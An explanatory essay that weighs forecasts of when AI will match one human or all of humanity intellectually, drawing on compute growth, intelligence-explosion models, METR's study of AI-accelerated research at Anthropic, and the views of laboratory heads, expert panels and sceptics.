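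Analysts measure AI hardware in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, using 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also found that capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would have reached about 45 million by December 2026, or 9 × 10²² operations a second. Figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) imply a similar total for July. The tracked sites held the equivalent of 12 million H100s, about 27 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so the world total would be about 44 million. The July total may be somewhat high because companies were still building some of the sites.

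More recent growth is slower. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. The next table gives the year in which AI chips would match eight billion brains at each rate.

| Operations a second per brain | H100s needed for humanity | Year at 3.3× growth | Year at 2.5× growth |
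|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 40 million | 2026 | 2026 |
| 10¹⁴ | 400 million | 2028 | 2029 |
| 10¹⁵ (best guess) | 4 billion | 2030 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁷ | 400 billion | 2034 | 2036 |
| 10²¹ | 4 million billion | 2042 | 2046 |

At the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range, AI hardware has therefore just overtaken humanity. At the top, it will take another eight to ten years. Each tenfold increase in the brain estimate adds about two years at the faster rate and two and a half at the slower one. Musk's 2024 forecast about "sentient compute", due in April 2029, would come true if a brain needs no more than about 1 or 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That figure is below Carlsmith's best guess but well within his range.

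We can't tell from these dates when AI will think as well as humanity does. Today's chips already perform as much computation as 90 million brains, on the best guess, but nobody can use them to do the mental work of 90 million people. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, 400 times the best guess for one brain, and no programmer could make it think like even one person.

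Carlsmith gives several reasons for such gaps. The right software may be very hard to create, and finding it by training takes far more computation than running it. One image-recognition program took a billion times as much computation to train as it uses to classify a picture. A computer can also be fast enough but have too little memory. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its connections, so his program had to rebuild the brain's anatomy at every time step. AI can therefore perform more operations than all human brains combined while lacking other ingredients of intelligence.

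### What four billion H100s would cost

The dates in the table also assume that companies can keep building data centers. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, holds the equivalent of 700,000 H100s and has 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and capital costs of $35 billion. The 4 billion H100s in the best-guess row would fill about 5,700 such sites. They would draw 6,300 gigawatts, nearly twice the world's average electricity use today, and cost $200 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

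Computing capacity has grown so fast partly because chips keep getting cheaper and more efficient. Even if they improve fourfold on both counts by 2030, the required capacity would still cost $50 trillion and draw 1,600 gigawatts. The 2030 and 2031 dates therefore come from extending a trend well past the point where anyone is likely to pay for it. If a brain needs only 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same assumptions give $5 trillion and 160 gigawatts, an enormous project but a conceivable one before 2031.

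Electricity may become the tightest limit in the United States, which has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, according to Mantell and Stewart. A report for the US Department of Energy, cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, found that data centers of all kinds used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023 and projected 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. Even the top of that range is less than three times the 2023 share. If AI computing grew 3.3-fold a year, it would grow almost 400-fold in five years, so efficiency would have to improve enormously or growth would have to slow.

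This problem affects the number of AI workers less, because better software can run more of them on the same chips. If hardware growth slows, the five-year forecast depends more on how fast AI itself improves.

### AI that improves AI

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His starting point is close to the single-human threshold, and if his argument is right, AI might reach the all-humanity threshold soon after.

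Good did not ask whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last. If a machine is twice as good at research but the next step takes four times as much research, progress slows down. In 2025 researchers at Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, expressed this condition as a number, $r$. It is the number of times that AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research put into it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling then takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before, and twice as many researchers are available to do it. The ratio between the times that successive doublings take is:

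$$\frac{T_{\text{next}}}{T_{\text{last}}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

Progress speeds up if $r$ is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If $r$ is 2, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the first five take less than three years in total. If $r$ is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If $r$ is 0.5, the next three take 24, 48 and 96 months, and the first five take 31 years in total.

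In practice people would also keep adding chips, so software that fell short of the condition would still improve, but without the explosion. No value of $r$ can hold forever, because there must be a limit to what a given chip can do. The Forethought researchers guessed that, once AI had fully automated AI research, software improvements alone would probably (about 60 percent) compress more than three years of progress into less than one. They gave only about a 20 percent chance to compressing more than ten years into one. They called the model a rough calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

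Nobody has measured $r$ reliably. Researchers estimate it from past progress, when people did the research while computing grew, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Epoch AI says much of the progress credited to better algorithms may have come from better training data, and much of the rest from a few inventions that only help in very large training runs. Ten thousand AI researchers with small budgets would struggle to discover more inventions like those.

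The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, models the same process in stages in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). AI first automates coding, then deciding which experiments are worth running, and only after that does the feedback become very fast. The first milestone is an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to code. This version of the model predicted a longer wait than the project's earlier one because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that milestone.

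By August 2026 the group had a new method for estimating when AI would reach the milestone, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred it to the others. The method starts with how many times as fast programmers work with AI as without it, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. A programmer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI today would work twice as fast after one doubling, three times as fast after two and five times as fast after three. Three months later, new evidence suggested that even this method underestimated the pace of progress.

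### How much AI speeds up research now

METR staff examined AI research at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on models, computing and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the central estimate that scores on Anthropic's combined index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

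The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other laboratories reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI was already strongest.

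Outsiders can't check the share that METR attributes to AI. METR discloses in the introduction to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors. Still, METR had seen the evidence and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so a moderate acceleration, caused mainly by AI, is more likely than none.

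Employees' own estimates are higher and less trustworthy. The median respondent in an Anthropic survey in March 2026 reported producing four times as much with AI. By November, there were informal reports of about twelve times as much (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). But when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of a different staff survey in May, it objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. In METR's own trial in early 2025, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

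The amount of code is easier to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company added in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, estimated what this meant for research as a whole. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model gives:

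$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

Some of the extra code is probably padding. In the 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate is that a researcher gets about 2.5 times as much done, but if the padding was near the middle of the trial's range, the figure could be close to 2.

A laboratory's progress rises by less than its researchers' output, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress grows with labor raised to the power of 0.55. If researchers got 2.8 times as much done, progress would be only 1.8 times as fast.

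Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's numbers that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, or 80 percent of a doubling if speed-ups multiply ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$). Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to get 2.6 times as much done. Cotra estimates about ten times. She reasons that software is only one source of better models, so it must improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. If experiments matter as much as labor, labor must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times, and by even more because the easy discoveries are made first. On her account, each researcher at Anthropic does ten days of work in a day, which a company can't achieve by hiring ten times as many people.

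The disagreement matters for the five-year forecast. If doubling the pace took a tenfold gain in labor, diminishing returns are severe, and the next doubling will need another very large gain. If a gain of two or three times was enough, many further doublings will each need only a relatively small gain. Cotra nevertheless expects rapid compounding because she thinks AI's contribution to labor is growing very fast.

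The most bullish version of the AI Futures Project's model, only three months old, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4 percent. The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and separately extrapolated several recent trends. Both approaches moved its forecast for automated AI research much earlier. One surprising estimate from one company is weak evidence for so large a change, but moving the forecast earlier is reasonable, because a model is probably wrong if something happens that it gave a 4 percent chance.

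Even without further acceleration, five years at a doubled pace would bring as much progress by 2031 as ten years at the old rate.

### Amdahl's law and the work that stays slow

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job helps only as much as the remaining part allows. If a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

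Suppose a research project takes five months of coding and five months of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project takes 5/8 + 5 = 5.6 months, which is 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take five months, so speeding up the coding can at most double the project's speed. If AI could instead make 90 percent of the work ten times faster, the project would be 5.3 times as fast, and speeding up that 90 percent further could never make it more than 10 times as fast.

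The law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but people change what they do when part of it takes less time. Kwa illustrates this with Anthropic's code. Suppose every hour of other work required a fixed amount of code. Even if code took researchers no time to produce, they could at most double the time they spent on other work, so they could use at most twice as much code. Anthropic's researchers produced eight times as much. Unless most of it was worthless, they had found ways to substitute code for other work, for example by running quick analyses they would once have skipped.

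Experiments are a harder limit, because each one uses chips that the company could use for training or for serving customers. Better judgment can get more out of the same chips, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, though so far mainly on problems with a clear score to improve. A method that shows its value only in a training run costing billions of dollars must still be tested in one, however good the AI that proposed it.

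Data is similarly scarce. A model can practice programming and mathematical proofs millions of times a day because a computer can check the results at once. It can't learn as quickly whether a school reform worked or a bridge design will last, since nobody finds out for years. This may be one reason AI has advanced fastest at tasks with clear answers. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year, but it was looking at a software laboratory, where most feedback is quick.

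Work outside software contains many steps that faster thinking can't shorten. A drug program might take four years of research and six of clinical trials. If AI did the research overnight, the trials would still take six years, so the program would be only 1.7 times as fast. A trial measuring five-year survival that began at the end of 2027 would end after Musk's deadline.

Such delays don't necessarily keep AI below the all-humanity threshold, because they slow people down too. If AI and all of the world's medical researchers competed to develop a cancer drug, both would have to wait for clinical trials, and AI could be clearly better at the research long before either had a drug to sell. Delays matter most when AI needs the results of the slow work to improve itself or to run more copies. A new chip factory takes about three years to build, so one that AI designed at the end of 2027 would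 make its first chips only a few months before the forecast's deadline.

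## What other forecasters expect

Few people other than Musk have predicted when AI will exceed the intellect of all humanity. Most forecasters predict an event they could recognize when it happened, such as AI replacing a company's researchers. These events are easier to reach than Musk's, so someone who expects one of them in 2030 may accept or reject his date of 2031, depending on how long they think the remaining progress would take.

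Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made the forecast closest to Musk's. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. If so, he said, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them by the end of 2028. His forecast is about the total amount of intellectual work, and its date is two and a half years earlier than the one Musk gave The Economist.

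### A panel polled during the trial

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May, so Musk testified in the middle of it.

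The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor. That is roughly an Expert system on Google DeepMind's scale, so the standard is lower than Musk's "any human", which could mean someone at the very top of a profession.

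Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI exists, and the year they expected if so. The median expert answered 80 percent and 2050, with a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047. The years assume that AGI does arrive before 2100, so an ordinary probability requires multiplying the two answers:

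$$0.80 \times 0.25 = 0.20$$

The typical expert saw about a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039. In court, Musk gave a date twelve years earlier for a harder standard. Part of the gap comes from the wording, because a single occupation in which AI lagged, or panelists who were slow to agree, would delay the date. These effects are unlikely to account for two decades.

Another survey question, closer to Musk's all-humanity threshold, asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave level 10 an average probability of 11 percent, and superforecasters gave it 8.5 percent. AI that exceeded all of humanity's intellect would presumably reach level 10 once people put it to use. If so, most of the panel thought Musk's forecast unlikely to come true even by 2040, nine years after his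 deadline.

The panel's short-term forecasts were already proving too slow while the survey was open. Experts forecast the length of software task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. That length was 1.5 hours on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which meant that more than four-fifths of the expected rise had already occurred.

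### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the largest surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it asked 2,778 of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers, without human help. They gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. When the survey asked about machines taking over every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists are more likely to take part.

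AI Impacts summed up its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Even so, *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the researchers' median date for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. An AI proof settled one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) review reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts on the forecasting panel put the likelihood of this kind of achievement by 2040 at 81 percent, while another quarter put it at only 30 percent.

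These misses weaken the case for the distant dates, but even a correct forecast about mathematics would not have shown when AI will run a hospital, where, unlike in mathematics, a computer can't check the answers.

Opinion also depends on which researchers are asked. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, and 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study of 25 researchers, found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The staff have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but they also own shares and work among people who expect AGI soon.

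In July 2026, 1,171 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that the laboratories were "very close" to AI that exceeds even the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, which amounts to the single-human threshold, but he gave no date. A survey covered in November by *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) found that more than half of the researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development, a view compatible with both short and long AGI timelines.

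### The heads of the laboratories

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that by April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The three executives disagree about how soon within that period it will arrive and what counts as AGI.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind discussed their own forecasts at Davos in January 2026, two days before Musk spoke there. Amodei stood by his earlier forecast that a model able to work at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Hassabis gave a 50 percent chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. He thought programming and mathematics would be easier to automate than natural science, where scientists may have to test an answer by experiment and finding the right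 question is harder than answering it.

Amodei's forecast nearly matches what Musk told the jury three months later. Hassabis gave a more cautious forecast for a similar standard, though he too runs a laboratory that benefits if people think AGI is near.

### Forecasts that moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its dates more than any other prominent group. On 2 April, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group moved its dates only slightly earlier. That month Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

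In the group's new update on 10 November, every author forecast that such AI would probably arrive in 2027. They define it as AI researchers so good that a company would rather rely on them alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. That standard is very high but covers only one field. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, which is close to Musk's forecast for 2027.

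Lifland and colleagues reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to futures that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. Most of these methods start from recent evidence about one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If the Anthropic evidence overstates the speed-up, most of the dates are too early. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors. They also assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, although they are campaigning for one.

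Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to a November report by Nextgov/FCW. In October, the investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) objects in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the prediction has no definition, so nobody will know how to grade it. Benaich graded his own ten predictions for the previous year, counting two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

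| Forecaster | Date of statement | Event | Date or probability | Nearest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers polled by AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Single-human |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Nobel-level work in many fields | 2026 or 2027 | Single-human |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | 50% by 2030 | Single-human, loosely |
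| Altman | February 2026 | More intellectual capacity inside data centers than outside | End of 2028 | All-humanity, by total work |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | AI replaces a company's programmers | Mid-2028 | Single-human, in one field |
| **Musk** | April 2026 | AI as smart as any human | 2027 | Single-human |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every desk occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | Between most-people and single-human |
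| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 | Between most-people and single-human |
| **Musk** | July 2026 | AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence | About 2031 | All-humanity |
| Benaich | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 | Unclear |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI replaces the best AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Single-human, in one field |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Single-human |
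| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Probably single-human |

### Who has been right so far

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the expert panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, yet he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent in September. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress. Todd estimated that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

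That means multiplying their waiting times by between one and three. Musk testified that AI would reach the single-human threshold by the end of 2027, about 20 months later, so the same correction would put it between then and spring 2031. His five years from July 2026 would become five to fifteen, ending between 2031 and 2041. Nobody knows whether a rule drawn from short forecasts holds for long ones, and a prediction about benchmarks is easier to get nearly right than one about everything humans can do.

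The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher picture. Of the five prominent predictions it had graded by September, the only one that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Musk's forecast for the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would be writing 90 percent of code. Five prominent predictions are a tiny and unrepresentative sample, and a pass-or-fail grade doesn't show how late a prediction was. Amodei's was not very late at his own company, where Claude wrote more than 80 percent of new code by May 2026.

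*AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario from Kokotajlo's group, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. The panel's forecasts on mathematics and programming were too slow, and they missed by a wider margin. Even the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

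### The sceptics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method, building products with it and reorganizing work around those products are separate steps, and the last can only happen slowly. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and retrained the workers.

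This argument is about AI's effects more than its abilities. AI could exceed humanity's intellect while most companies were still deciding how to use it. The economic results of 2026 fit the argument well. Todd, who thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI, agrees that it has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI has as much room to improve on people in most real work as it does in chess. Elections are hard to predict mainly because so much depends on chance and on facts nobody has, and a cleverer forecaster can't overcome either problem. They therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, AI could exceed humanity by a wide margin in some fields and hardly at all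 in others, and adding up total intelligence would hide the difference.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 count against the broader version of this view, because they showed that performance far above the best human level was possible in a field where people had worked for centuries. They don't refute the two specific predictions, because mathematics doesn't involve luck, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned against inferring success in messy work from success on tasks with clear answers.

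Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found a company that builds "world models", believes that language models will never reach human-level intelligence however large they become. He compares their training with a child's. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly 2 million bytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

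A young child takes in about as much data through sight as there is in all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The child learns from this data how objects fall, break and disappear from view. Yann LeCun argues that text describes such things in too little detail for a model to learn them, and he wants systems that predict the consequences of actions in the physical world.

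LeCun's view has some support, since the models' errors in 2026 were concentrated in visual perception and robots still lag far behind software. But the best models improved quickly on visual questions during the year, and many of them now train on images as well as text. LeCun responds to the proofs by granting that language models do well in mathematics and programming, which mostly involve manipulating symbols. He thinks current methods suit only that part of intelligence and the rest needs another invention. This position is coherent, but the part that would need a new invention shrinks each time existing methods succeed in another field.

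After Musk's April 2024 forecast for the end of 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet him $1 million against it. Musk did not accept, and Marcus would have won. Marcus mainly argues that neural networks do well on problems resembling their training data and fail unpredictably on others, so their mistakes are hard to foresee and fix. As he would expect, the strongest models still get a few simple questions wrong nearly every time.

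Marcus's record on mathematics is worse. He called a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, "pure fantasy", but Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw what happened in mathematics. Marcus can reply that many of the new proofs used Lean, a program that follows explicit logical rules, and that he has long advocated combining neural networks with programs of that kind. He said much the same about Google DeepMind's earlier mathematical systems. That is a fair point about design, but it doesn't support a forecast of slow progress, because laboratories can use whatever combination works.

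Marcus offered Musk a clearer test in 2022, a $100,000 bet that by 2029 AI would not manage three of five tasks: explaining what is happening in a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The formal proofs of 2026 suggest that AI is close to managing the last task, while cooking looks hardest. Marcus could lose this bet and still be right about 2027, since a machine could do three of these tasks without matching the best person in every field.

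### Stuart Russell's testimony

Stuart Russell, Musk's only expert witness on AI itself, testified before the jury in Oakland on 4 May 2026, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026). He described a race to build AGI. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that figures at Google DeepMind, among others, had voiced the same worry, "that they were in a race that they couldn't pull out of". A laboratory that slows down for safety hands the lead to one that doesn't, so each may keep going even if all would prefer to stop.

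Russell did not give a year for AGI in this coverage. He had little reason to, because Musk's lawyers needed him to explain why it mattered who controlled OpenAI. So his testimony neither supports nor undermines Musk's 2027 date. It does give forecasters a reason to doubt that companies will slow down on their own.

### Early, late or in the middle

Hardly any forecasters still predict when AI will surpass most people intellectually, because by April 2026 it had already done so on a broad set of mental tasks. Musk's claim about this was unremarkable among people who follow the field, and by December the evidence had made it somewhat outdated.

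In April, Musk's date for the single-human threshold was among the earliest. Amodei agreed with it, but Hassabis gave only even odds by 2030, Kokotajlo expected AI to replace programmers in mid-2028, and the expert panel expected AI to meet an easier standard around 2050. By December, Musk's forecast was near the middle of those made by specialists who forecast AI full time. The AI Futures Project gave roughly even odds by about the same date, and Sentinel's forecast was about a year later. Musk's date was still much earlier than the broader panel's, but its members had last answered in May, before AI's results in mathematics and METR's study of Anthropic.

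His date for AI exceeding all of humanity's intellect is harder to compare with other forecasts. Most of the panel would call 2031 much too early. The AI Futures Project might call it late, because *AI 2027* has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. If automated AI researchers arrived in 2027, the same pace could lead to superintelligence in about 2028. Altman's date is also earlier than Musk's, although it concerns only the amount of work. In April 2026 Musk's date was earlier than almost every other forecast except Altman's. By December, although he had barely changed it, his date fell between two camps about twenty years apart.
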